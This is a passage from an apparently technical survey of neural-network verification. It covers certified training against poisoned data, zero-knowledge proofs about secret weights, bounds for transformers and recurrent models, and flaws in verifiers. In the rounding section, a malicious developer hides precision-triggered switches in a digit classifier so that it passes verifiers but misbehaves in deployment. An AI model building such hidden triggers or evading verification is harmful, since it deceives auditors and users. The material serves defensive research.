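2. For weights in that interval, an unaltered gradient lies between −1.1 and −0.9. Allowing for the altered label, the average lies between −1.3 and −0.7. The lowest possible new weight is 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.625, and the highest is 0.55 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.875.

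After two steps, f(x) is therefore at least 0.625 for every x in [1, 2], whatever the attacker did to the label. This proves that the rule f(x) ≥ 0.6 holds on that region for every possible run.

The true range of w after two steps is narrower, from 0.675 to 0.825. The interval calculation is looser because it combines the lowest weight, 0.45, with the gradient at the highest weight, 0.55. This error compounds, and after ten steps the interval extends 5.7 to either side of the honest result, although the attacker can't move the weight by more than 0.1.

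In a network with several layers, the method carries intervals forwards to the outputs and then backwards to the gradients. If the attacker can alter n examples, the method finds, for each weight, the n examples that could change its gradient the most. These examples may differ between weights, which makes the bound looser still. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, a single one could have an unlimited gradient, so the developer has to clip every gradient to a fixed range during the actual training. With the extra computation, training typically takes less than twice as long.

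Sosnin and colleagues applied the interval version to four larger tasks:

| Task | Examples in the dataset | What they trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2.05 million | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | A meaningful limit on the error even if every record may change slightly |
| MNIST with flipped labels | 60,000 | One linear layer on 32 features | Certificates in a few seconds |
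| Retinal scans | 97,477 | The last dense layer of a small image network | Guaranteed accuracy stays above the level before fine-tuning until about 600 of the 6,000 labels in a batch may be wrong |
| Steering a car | 31,573 | The dense layers of PilotNet, a driving network | A limit on the steering error that loosens as more labels may change |

These certificates are useful partly because the training runs were short. The MNIST run took only three gradient steps, each on all 60,000 images. An older method, which trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data and takes a vote, needed about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every MNIST test.

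Rules over an input region are harder to certify, because the inputs and the weights both vary. Sosnin and colleagues also let an attacker change every pixel of the retinal scans at test time. A change of 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data.

Exact calculations remove the looseness but take far longer. On a toy problem with 128 points and ten weights, the interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. Encoding the whole training run as one optimisation problem reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues also include the test predictions in the problem, which makes the method complete (*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, 2026). They tested it only on models with a single linear layer. On a set of 100 points, the solver found the exact worst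 case within an hour only for five or fewer flipped labels.

The newest work uses the interval method for a different purpose, bounding how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) applied the method to classifiers trained on the outputs of small language models. They report that the bounds can become too loose to be useful as networks get deeper or training gets longer.

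All these certificates depend on the developer having used the stated starting weights, order of examples and training settings. They protect against whoever supplied the data, but not against a dishonest developer. An auditor with access to the data could repeat the calculation. Otherwise, the developer has to prove how the network was trained without disclosing the data or the weights.

### Proving facts about secret weights

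A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover, here the developer, convince an auditor that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. An honest developer can always convince the auditor of a true statement, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor of a false one. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the network's weights without revealing them, and every later proof refers to those weights.

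Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, use such proofs to limit how far a released model can differ from a trusted base model. They consider three kinds of limit on the change:

- **Small:** the square root of the sum of squared changes in a weight matrix is at most ε.
- **Low-rank:** the change to a matrix is a sum of at most r simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning, produces changes of this kind.
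- **Sparse:** at most k weights change.

The sparse proof lets an auditor check millions of weights without seeing them. The developer commits to a list of at most k changes, and the auditor picks a random number for every weight. The developer then multiplies each change by its weight's random number and adds up the results, once using the differences between the two committed models and once using the list. If the list omits any change, the two totals almost certainly differ. The arithmetic uses a finite set of more than 10⁷⁶ numbers, so a false list has less than a 1 in 10⁷⁶ chance of passing. The low-rank proof uses a similar random test.

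Shang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and then applied all three proofs to it.

| Part of GPT-2 | Limit on the change | Proof size | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 attention matrices | Rank at most 8 | 106 KB | 1.4 min | 0.96 ms |
| 24 feed-forward matrices | Size at most 3.0 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 min | 9.4 ms |
| Embedding | At most 200 weights | 30 KB | 12 s | 0.10 ms |
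| Total | | 1.7 MB | 6.2 min | 10.5 ms |

The prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so a secure version would have different running times. More seriously, the published proof that the size-limit test rejects large changes uses an inequality in the wrong direction. In this test, the auditor gives each individual change a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and repeats this 40 times. The overall change passes if every total is below a threshold. With the stated formula and an error rate of 0.005, the threshold is 4.4ε, and a change of size 1.5ε would pass about 87% of the time. The paper reports that the prototype rejected 498 of 500 such changes, which is inconsistent with that formula. The low-rank and sparse proofs do not depend on the flawed argument.

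### Proving the whole run

A proof about the difference between two models doesn't show which data or algorithm produced that difference. To show that, the developer has to include every training step in the statement being proved, with its forward pass, backward pass and weight update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that this is much harder than proving a single run of a network, because training is long, often random, and carries information from each step to the next.

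*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on the image network VGG-11. Restricting training to low-rank updates makes each step much faster to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At rank 8, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. The proof for a full run is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds.

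Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how the trained model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. The auditor can check it in under half a second. However, a low loss on the chosen texts does not prove that the model obeys a rule across a whole input region.

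### From the procedure or the weights to the behaviour

The running example shows why a limit on the weights isn't enough. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − w × ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], with the rule f(x) ≥ −0.5.

Suppose the trusted base model has w = 1, and somebody changes w to 3. Only one weight has changed, so the update is sparse and has rank one, and both proofs would succeed. But f(1) falls from 1 to −1, which breaks the rule.

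A limit of 0.5 on the size of the change would prevent this. ReLU(x) is at most 1 on the region, so the output can change by no more than w does, and the base model's lowest output is 0. This calculation is the added proof that connects the weights to the behaviour. The limit does not guarantee the rule f(x) ≤ 1, because the base model meets that rule with no slack and even a tiny change can break it. For example, changing w to 0.99 raises f(1) to 1.01.

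For larger networks, the added proof must bound the outputs for every input in the region and every permitted setting of the weights. Locally invariant domains give such a proof for average accuracy. Shang and colleagues do not attempt one, and state that their method limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves.

A proof that the developer followed the procedure has the same limitation. In the earlier example of certified training with a weak penalty, a run that followed the procedure ended at w = 0.7, where IBP could not prove f(x) ≥ −0.5. Proof of the run establishes that the network meets a specification only if a theorem shows that the procedure always produces networks that meet it. Such a theorem exists for a guarantee by construction, but it holds for all weights, so the auditor only needs to know that the released network has the right architecture, and a proof of the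 run adds nothing to the guarantee.

When the weights are secret, proving the network's behaviour directly may be simpler than checking the training run. The survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to the data and weights, and auditors can later request the result of a function of their choice, with a proof that the result is correct. That function could be an IBP calculation for the specification, which takes little compute. If the resulting bound satisfies the specification, the auditor has a proof for the whole region without seeing the weights. This would work only if the network's IBP bounds were tight enough, so certified training could make such an audit practical.

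## Do these methods work on transformers and language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far classify images or control vehicles. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, whose attention layers are hard to bound because they multiply uncertain quantities together. It is also unclear which input region a proof about text should cover, because there is no agreed mathematical description of the set of sentences that share a meaning.

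### Why attention loosens bounds

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. It represents each token by a vector, and an attention layer computes three new vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token j is to token i, the layer multiplies i's query by j's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

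weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

Token i's new vector is the average of all the values, using these weights.

Attention multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the uncertain input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. Suppose the query and key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product, x², lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two factors as independent.

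Linear bounds also lose precision. Let q lie between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Since (q − q_L)(k − k_L) is never negative,

qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L.

The error of this bound is (q − q_L)(k − k_L). It is zero when either q or k is at its lower limit and largest when both are at their upper limits, where it equals the product of the two interval widths. The same construction from the upper limits gives another plane, which is exact where this one is loosest.

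An earlier transformer verifier always used the same one of two planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two. They write the higher of the two planes as one plane plus ReLU(z), where z is the difference between them, then replace ReLU(z) with CROWN's lower line, αz. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid blend, so they can use gradients to search for a good one. They tested the method on sentiment classifiers, letting the vector of one word vary. On six-layer classifiers, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier did, but on one-layer classifiers it made little difference.

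Softmax is also hard to bound tightly, because its weights must add up to 1 and bounding each weight separately ignores that constraint. For example, if two tokens have values 10 and 11 and both scores vary between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The true weighted average is between 10.27 and 10.73, but bounding the weights separately gives a range from 5.6 to 15.4.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact minimum of such an average over the score intervals. In the worst case, the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the others have their lowest. Once the K tokens are sorted by value, a program only has to check K + 1 ways of dividing them into these two groups. Because this minimum is exact, no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone.

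They tried this on small attention networks that split each MNIST digit into 16 patches, with pixel changes of up to 0.03. When the networks only had to tell 0 from 1, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In synthetic tests, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. The strongest attacks at 32 tokens still left the correct answer ahead on average, so loose bounds probably explain many of the failures to certify.

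### Vision transformers in the 2026 competition

The verification competition included two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 photographs, each with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their developers, the α,β-CROWN team, kept them shallow and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier.

| Layers | Patches per photograph | Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
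| 2 | 4 | PGD at 2/255 | 59.78% |
| 3 | 16 | PGD at 1/255, plus an IBP loss with weight 0.01 | 62.21% |

The specification allowed every colour value to change by up to 1/255. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved it for 123 of the 200 photographs, Vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70. The results combine both networks, so they do not show whether the IBP loss helped.

Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. The benchmark's developers had removed photographs for which an attack found a counterexample and those that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. A tool that wrongly reported proofs would therefore probably not have lost points here. ACT lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs independent confirmation.

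Even with these simplifications, the transformers are much less accurate than the convolutional network from certified training, which had 83.54% clean accuracy at twice the radius.

### Which region contains a meaning?

The benchmark of small sentence classifiers mentioned earlier, safeNLP, shows how researchers choose a region for text. One of its datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, since EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other concerns medical queries. The developers built each specification in four steps:

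1. Take a sentence that the classifier should flag, and generate variants by changing characters and words and by having Vicuna, a language model, paraphrase it.
2. Use Sentence-BERT, another language model, to turn each variant into an embedding of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Require a classifier with about 4,000 weights to flag every point in the box.

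Verifiers proved only 418 of the 1,080 specifications. Neither a proof nor a counterexample translates directly into a statement about sentences, because the box of embeddings does not match the set of sentences that share a meaning. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and three variants lay at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 1). The smallest box containing them also contains (1, 0), which may match no sentence, or one with a different meaning. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the real paraphrases filled a ball touching every side of a 30-dimensional box, the ball would take up about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box's volume. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no user could produce by typing.

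A real paraphrase may also lie outside the box, for example at (1.2, 0.5), if the generator did not produce it. A larger box would contain more paraphrases, but also more sentences that the classifier should not flag. The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, whose output the specification starts from.

Defining the region by edits to the text itself avoids some of these problems. *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) trains text classifiers with a Lipschitz limit for this distance. If one edit can change each class's score by at most 1, a class that leads by 3 is certain to still lead after one edit. Such a region contains only real strings of characters, but it leaves out most paraphrases. It can also include sentences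 with the opposite meaning, because a single edit can turn "now" into "not".

Another option is to compute, for each word, a box that contains the vectors of the word and its listed synonyms. With eight synonyms for each of 512 words, these boxes cover all of the about 10⁴⁸⁸ versions of a document that the synonyms allow. They still contain points that match no word, which makes the proof harder than necessary.

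### Models that read text of any length

Xie and Alanwar use synonym boxes to study networks that read one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. In Mamba and minGRU, each number in a layer's state follows the rule

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t.

The decay a_t is between 0 and 1, and u_t adds new information. Both depend on the current tokens and a few before them, but not on the state.

Interval bounds suit this rule because a_t is never negative, so each new limit comes from a limit that the old state could actually reach. With a_t = 0.9 and u_t between −0.1 and 0.1, a state that starts at zero lies between −(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and 1 − 0.9ᵗ after t steps. IBP gives exactly this range, which stays within [−1, 1] however long the text is.

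Other state updates rotate the state, and boxes handle rotation badly. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state variables, p and q, and an input x_t between −ε and ε:

new p = 0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x_t,
new q = −0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x_t.

Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85% of its length, so the true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But the upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. The IBP box therefore grows by 20% per step (0.85 × 1.41 ≈ 1.2), plus the effect of the new input. Its half-width after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), or more than 20,000ε after 50 steps.

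A disk stays the same shape when it turns, so bounding the state by a disk avoids this growth. In two trained networks with rotating states, the box bounds became too large for the computer to represent on almost every document after 1,024 tokens of added context. With the same weights, disk bounds certified about 90% of the documents against tiny changes, even as the context length goes to infinity.

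Older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, pose a different problem because their decay factors depend on the state. On trained LSTMs and GRUs, IBP could not certify any change to a token 128 or more positions before the end. CROWN still gave useful bounds 64 positions from the end, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute.

The result for Mamba is exact only when the limits on a_t and u_t are given, and computing those limits can be very imprecise. IBP overstated the effect of tiny changes by a factor of 508 to 178,000 in ordinarily trained networks, but by a factor of about 2 or less after certified training.

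### What certified training achieved on text

Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer networks, with vectors of 64 numbers per token, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They wrote down their predictions and success criteria before the main runs, and several predictions failed.

Mamba and minGRU lost their proofs from standard IBP training on ordinary documents when the context was unlimited, though the researchers had expected the proofs to carry over. This happened mainly because bounds on short documents miss the slowly changing parts of the state. The researchers stopped the test because of the lost proofs and because clean accuracy in this study was only 62% to 68%.

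A second study used a gentler schedule and the bound for repeated passages, and capped the network's memory at about 512 tokens. With these changes, minGRU averaged 83.7% clean accuracy, and 72.2% of documents had a proof for every number of repetitions. Mamba kept 99% of its proofs when the passage repeated, but missed the accuracy target in two of three runs.

The cap also has a drawback, which is that after 4,096 further neutral words, the capped networks retained no detectable trace of the review they were supposed to classify. The proofs also do not cover arbitrary added text. When the added text could be any sequence made from a single neutral token, 85.5% of documents had a proof with Mamba and 75.7% with minGRU, but no documents had a proof with either network when the text could use eight different tokens.

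On the networks from the first study, with no added context, CROWN-IBP certified 9% to 48% of the documents, compared with 38.5% to 59% for plain IBP. Xie and Alanwar note that CROWN-IBP's limits on the hidden values were looser than those from their own version of IBP.

### How far are these results from large language models?

The largest language models in this work are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study them without retraining them. Their method represents uncertain values as polynomials, so it can keep the product of a query and a key exact and enforce the rule that attention weights add up to 1.

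One experiment tested whether GPT-2 small's most likely next token could be shown to stay the same when every number in the input vectors changes by up to 0.002. This succeeded for 45 of 50 prompts when only the 20 leading candidates were compared, and for 20 of 50 when the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was included. The 0.002 limit is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no other text. The results also rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. An attack found no counterexample, but that is weaker evidence than a proof.

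Training with a Lipschitz limit scales to a similar size but greatly reduces accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a transformer with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz constant below 10. The model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching that accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, at which a lead of 1 between the top two scores guarantees the prediction only within a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. For images, *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) uses a transformer variant that shifts image features instead of using attention, and reports that training for large margins still restricted the weights strongly.

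| Network | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifiers | 4,000 weights | 418 of 1,080 boxes of embeddings proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | 123 of 200 selected photographs proved by α,β-CROWN |
| minGRU for film reviews | 2 layers, width 64 | Proofs for 72.2% of documents, with synonyms and a repeated passage |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million weights | Next token stable for 40% of prompts, using a sampled error estimate |
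| Lipschitz-limited transformer | 145 million weights | Constant below 10, but 21% next-token accuracy |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million weights | Main target of attention in the second layer stable in 41.1% of cases, using a sampled error estimate |

Today's largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, over a thousand times as many as GPT-2 small. They also read far longer inputs. An attention layer that scores every pair of tokens computes 256 scores for 16 tokens but ten billion for 100,000. On GPT-2 medium, Zhang and colleagues already needed about 45 minutes per prompt to bound attention in one layer. Even with faster bounds, the specification would still be missing, because a rule such as "never help with a crime" does not describe a box of inputs.

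### Verifying a small part of a large system

Proofs about individual components are more realistic. Earlier research identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name. When the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005, one head could be proved to keep its main target of attention in all 60 prompts, and the other in only one. The second head was also less reliable on the unmodified prompts, attending to the expected word in 36 of them. These first-layer results do not depend on the sampled error estimate.

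A developer can also screen a large model's inputs with a small verified classifier, as Ladner and colleagues suggest. If the classifier flags a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, ordinary code can return a fixed disclosure, and nobody has to prove anything about the large model's reply. The classifiers with certified weight sets were similar, with a small trainable layer on top of frozen embeddings. Certified training takes little compute at this size, and training on a bound for each box might raise the share of successful proofs above the 39% that safeNLP's attack-based training achieved.

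A probe works in a similar way but reads the large model's internal values. If the probe is linear, interval arithmetic gives its exact lowest score over a box of internal values, so this step needs no verifier. It is harder to prove that every rephrasing of a prompt produces internal values inside the box, because that again requires bounds on the large model.

Filters and probes also need a test for false alarms. Every safeNLP specification requires the classifier to flag the sentence, so a filter that flagged every message would satisfy all 1,080 of them.

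## Where do guarantees from training and checks of the finished model come apart?

The certified-training methods with the best results, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, use a loss that does not itself guarantee the network's behaviour, so a verifier must prove it after training. To measure how often the verifier fails to finish, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%, ran out of time, using 832 hours of computing in total.

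α,β-CROWN timed out most often, on 14.33% of the images, for a wide network trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255. It proved the network robust on 60.28% of the images, so the true share on which the network is robust lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the network of standard width, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network therefore has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust.

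Kaulen turned 60 of these checks, both easy and hard, into a benchmark for the 2026 competition. Of these, 18 had timed out before. The tools had six minutes per check on average.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

SuperSimple, which never branches, found as many counterexamples as the best tools but did not complete a single proof.

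### Which verifier should training aim for?

The ranking of training methods depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 2/255 with published settings and checked them with CROWN alone, without branching. They also attacked the networks, which gives an upper limit on the share of images that any verifier could prove robust.

| Training method | Proved by CROWN | Withstood the attack |
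|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The two older methods have higher certified accuracy than SABR and MTL-IBP with CROWN alone, but lower certified accuracy with a complete verifier. The settings for SABR and MTL-IBP were chosen for complete verification, so both might do better with CROWN if they were tuned for it. The choice of verifier matters less at larger radii. For the original MTL-IBP networks, complete verification raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24% at a radius of 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255.

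This matters most when the proof has to be computed during use. A vehicle cannot wait 1,000 seconds for each camera image. An engineer with one fixed region has to run the proof only once, before deployment, so it can take days.

Long time limits also make research take much more computing time. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, and the same networks remained on the Pareto fronts. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. They argue that researchers should train networks that can be verified quickly instead of continually raising time limits to verify a few more images, partly because long verification runs restrict the field to groups with large computers.

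### Do certificates carry over to new inputs?

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images, which are outside the training set. If those images also played no part in choosing the network, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far certified accuracy on new images from the same source is likely to fall below the measured figure. With 10,000 test images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a certified accuracy of 66.04% would mean at least 64.8% on new images.

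In practice, researchers often use the test set to choose a network. If they pick the best of 300 networks this way, the margin grows to 2.1 points, and that figure assumes the 300 candidates were fixed in advance. An automatic search breaks this assumption because it chooses each new candidate based on earlier results. This may partly explain why Kaulen and colleagues got worse networks when they tuned on separate images. The remedy is to set aside images that nobody uses until the final check.

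Such a margin does not cover images from a different source. Ladner and colleagues list a traffic-sign network that recognised 96.45% of German test signs, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese signs from the classes the countries share. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so it could be at most 81.50% on the Chinese signs, however high it was on the German ones.

A developer can also run the verifier on each photograph as it arrives. If someone has already changed each pixel by up to ε, the original lies in the ball of radius ε around the altered photograph. A proof that the network assigns the same class throughout that ball therefore shows that the change did not affect the answer. The answer may still be wrong, since the photograph has no label to check it against.

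A proof over one fixed region covers every measurement inside it, including those not seen in training. The network may still fail outside the region. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5 × ReLU(x) satisfies f(x) ≥ −0.5 everywhere on [−1, 1], but f(4) = −1. Ordinary code can check whether each measurement is within the region's limits and switch to a backup system if it isn't.

### Proofs about exact numbers, networks that round

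Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, a common 64-bit number format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Adding 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in that order gives 0, but adding 2^53 and −2^53 first gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision. Evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit single precision and 1 in double precision.

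A neuron often adds hundreds of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the mathematical network and the running program the "implementation gap".

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can miss outputs of the deployed network even if it rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. Every step in this order is exact, and the result is 512. If 2^53 comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that uses the first order computes the interval [512, 512], which does not contain the 0 that a network using the second order would produce. Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help either, because the deployed network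 still rounds.

To show that this could be exploited, Szász and colleagues built such sums into a classifier for handwritten digits. The result of the sum determined whether the network gave its normal answers or wrong ones. One version classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another classified 98.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled them one by one.

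None of the eight verifiers tested, two of which are part of α,β-CROWN, reliably detected the switch based on precision or the one based on 512 ones, although the second switch never triggered in the eight computing environments tried. These networks are the work of a malicious developer. In a network built without malice, rounding is a danger mainly where the output comes very close to breaking the rule.

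One remedy is to fix the order, precision and rounding of the deployed program and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues recommend this but do not provide such a verifier. Another is a safety margin that covers every order. A textbook result limits the error from adding n numbers to about

(n − 1) × u × the sum of their absolute values,

where u is 2^−53 in double precision and 2^−24 in single precision. For the 512 ones, this gives about 1,026, which is more than the actual difference of 512. For a neuron that adds 1,000 terms in single precision, with absolute values that sum to 100, it gives 0.006. The margin has to grow from layer to layer, and it does not cover faster convolution algorithms that compute different sums.

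A third option is to verify the program's code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

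### Does rounding affect guarantees by construction?

Rounding can break these guarantees too. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises, so the output of a network of SoftSigns and non-negative weights never decreases as its input rises. But Manino and colleagues show that in single precision SoftSign drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Such a network can therefore slightly violate a rule that its output must never decrease as its input rises.

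Rounding can also break the guarantee of a correction layer. Suppose three outputs must sum to at most 2, the raw outputs are all 1, and the computer keeps three decimal digits. HardNet's formula subtracts a third of the excess from each output. The computer rounds 1/3 to 0.333, so each output becomes 0.667 and the sum is 2.001. Lowering the limit in the formula to 1.99 solves this. A layer that computes min(z, 1) needs no margin, because comparing two numbers involves no rounding.

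POLICE shifts a bias only far enough to bring the last corner of the region to the point where the ReLU switches. Rounding can leave that corner on the wrong side, which puts a small kink inside the region. A slightly larger shift prevents this.

### When the verifier itself is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is hard to notice. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

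Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, test verifiers on networks with counterexamples they planted. They pick a point near the edge of a ball and train the network to misclassify it, but only narrowly, since an obvious error would be easy to find. They also use adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the ball correctly. They keep the attacks from the last 300 rounds in the loss so that training against new attacks doesn't undo the progress against older ones.

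This produced 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks that a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps failed to find. Any proof for one of these balls is false, and three well-known verifiers produced such proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average. On one of these networks, both "proved" every false specification. They use the same library to compute bounds, and it wrongly assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends. The library's developers have since fixed the error.
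- The 2023 version of Marabou failed on a tanh network and on vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to the external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

Two verifiers can therefore accept the same false proof because they share code. Checking with a second verifier is more informative if it uses its own bounding software.

The competition has adopted this kind of test. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance of the SoundnessBench benchmark had a counterexample in 2025. The 2026 version also included instances where tools could earn points with a proof. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 instances correctly, but one penalty put it behind Vibecheck, which had 53 correct answers and no penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. Tools can be penalised for a false proof or for a missing or invalid counterexample, and the published counts don't separate these errors.

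In 2026, the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. They previously accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the rule, so a true rule could count as false. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the output never exceeds 1, so the rule f(x) ≤ 1.00005 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1 would count as a counterexample, and a tool that proved the rule would contradict it.

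Now the input must lie exactly in the region, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the rule with no tolerance applied, the counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking the rule, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools keep theirs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so very close cases are still decided by convention.

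A longer-term remedy is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. For the rule f(x) ≤ 1 in the running example, CROWN would only have to output the slope it chose, α = 1. Checking this takes one line of algebra and doesn't require trusting the program that found α. A branch-and-bound proof would list every piece of the region and its bound. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

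### Four definitions of robustness

Training and verification can also disagree about the rule itself. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguish four definitions of robustness that researchers use. For every input x within ε of an example x₀, they require the following:

- **Classification robustness:** the correct class has the highest score.
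- **Strong classification robustness:** the correct class has a probability above a fixed value, such as 52%.
- **Standard robustness:** the output differs from the output at x₀ by at most δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** the output differs from the output at x₀ by at most L times the distance between x and x₀.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, and strong classification robustness with a threshold above 50% implies classification robustness. But neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other. If the correct class's probability falls from 99% to 60%, the network violates standard robustness for a small δ, but the predicted class stays the same. If the top two classes are almost tied, a change well below δ can change the predicted class.

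Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and used Marabou to measure how many test images satisfied each definition.

| Training objective | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

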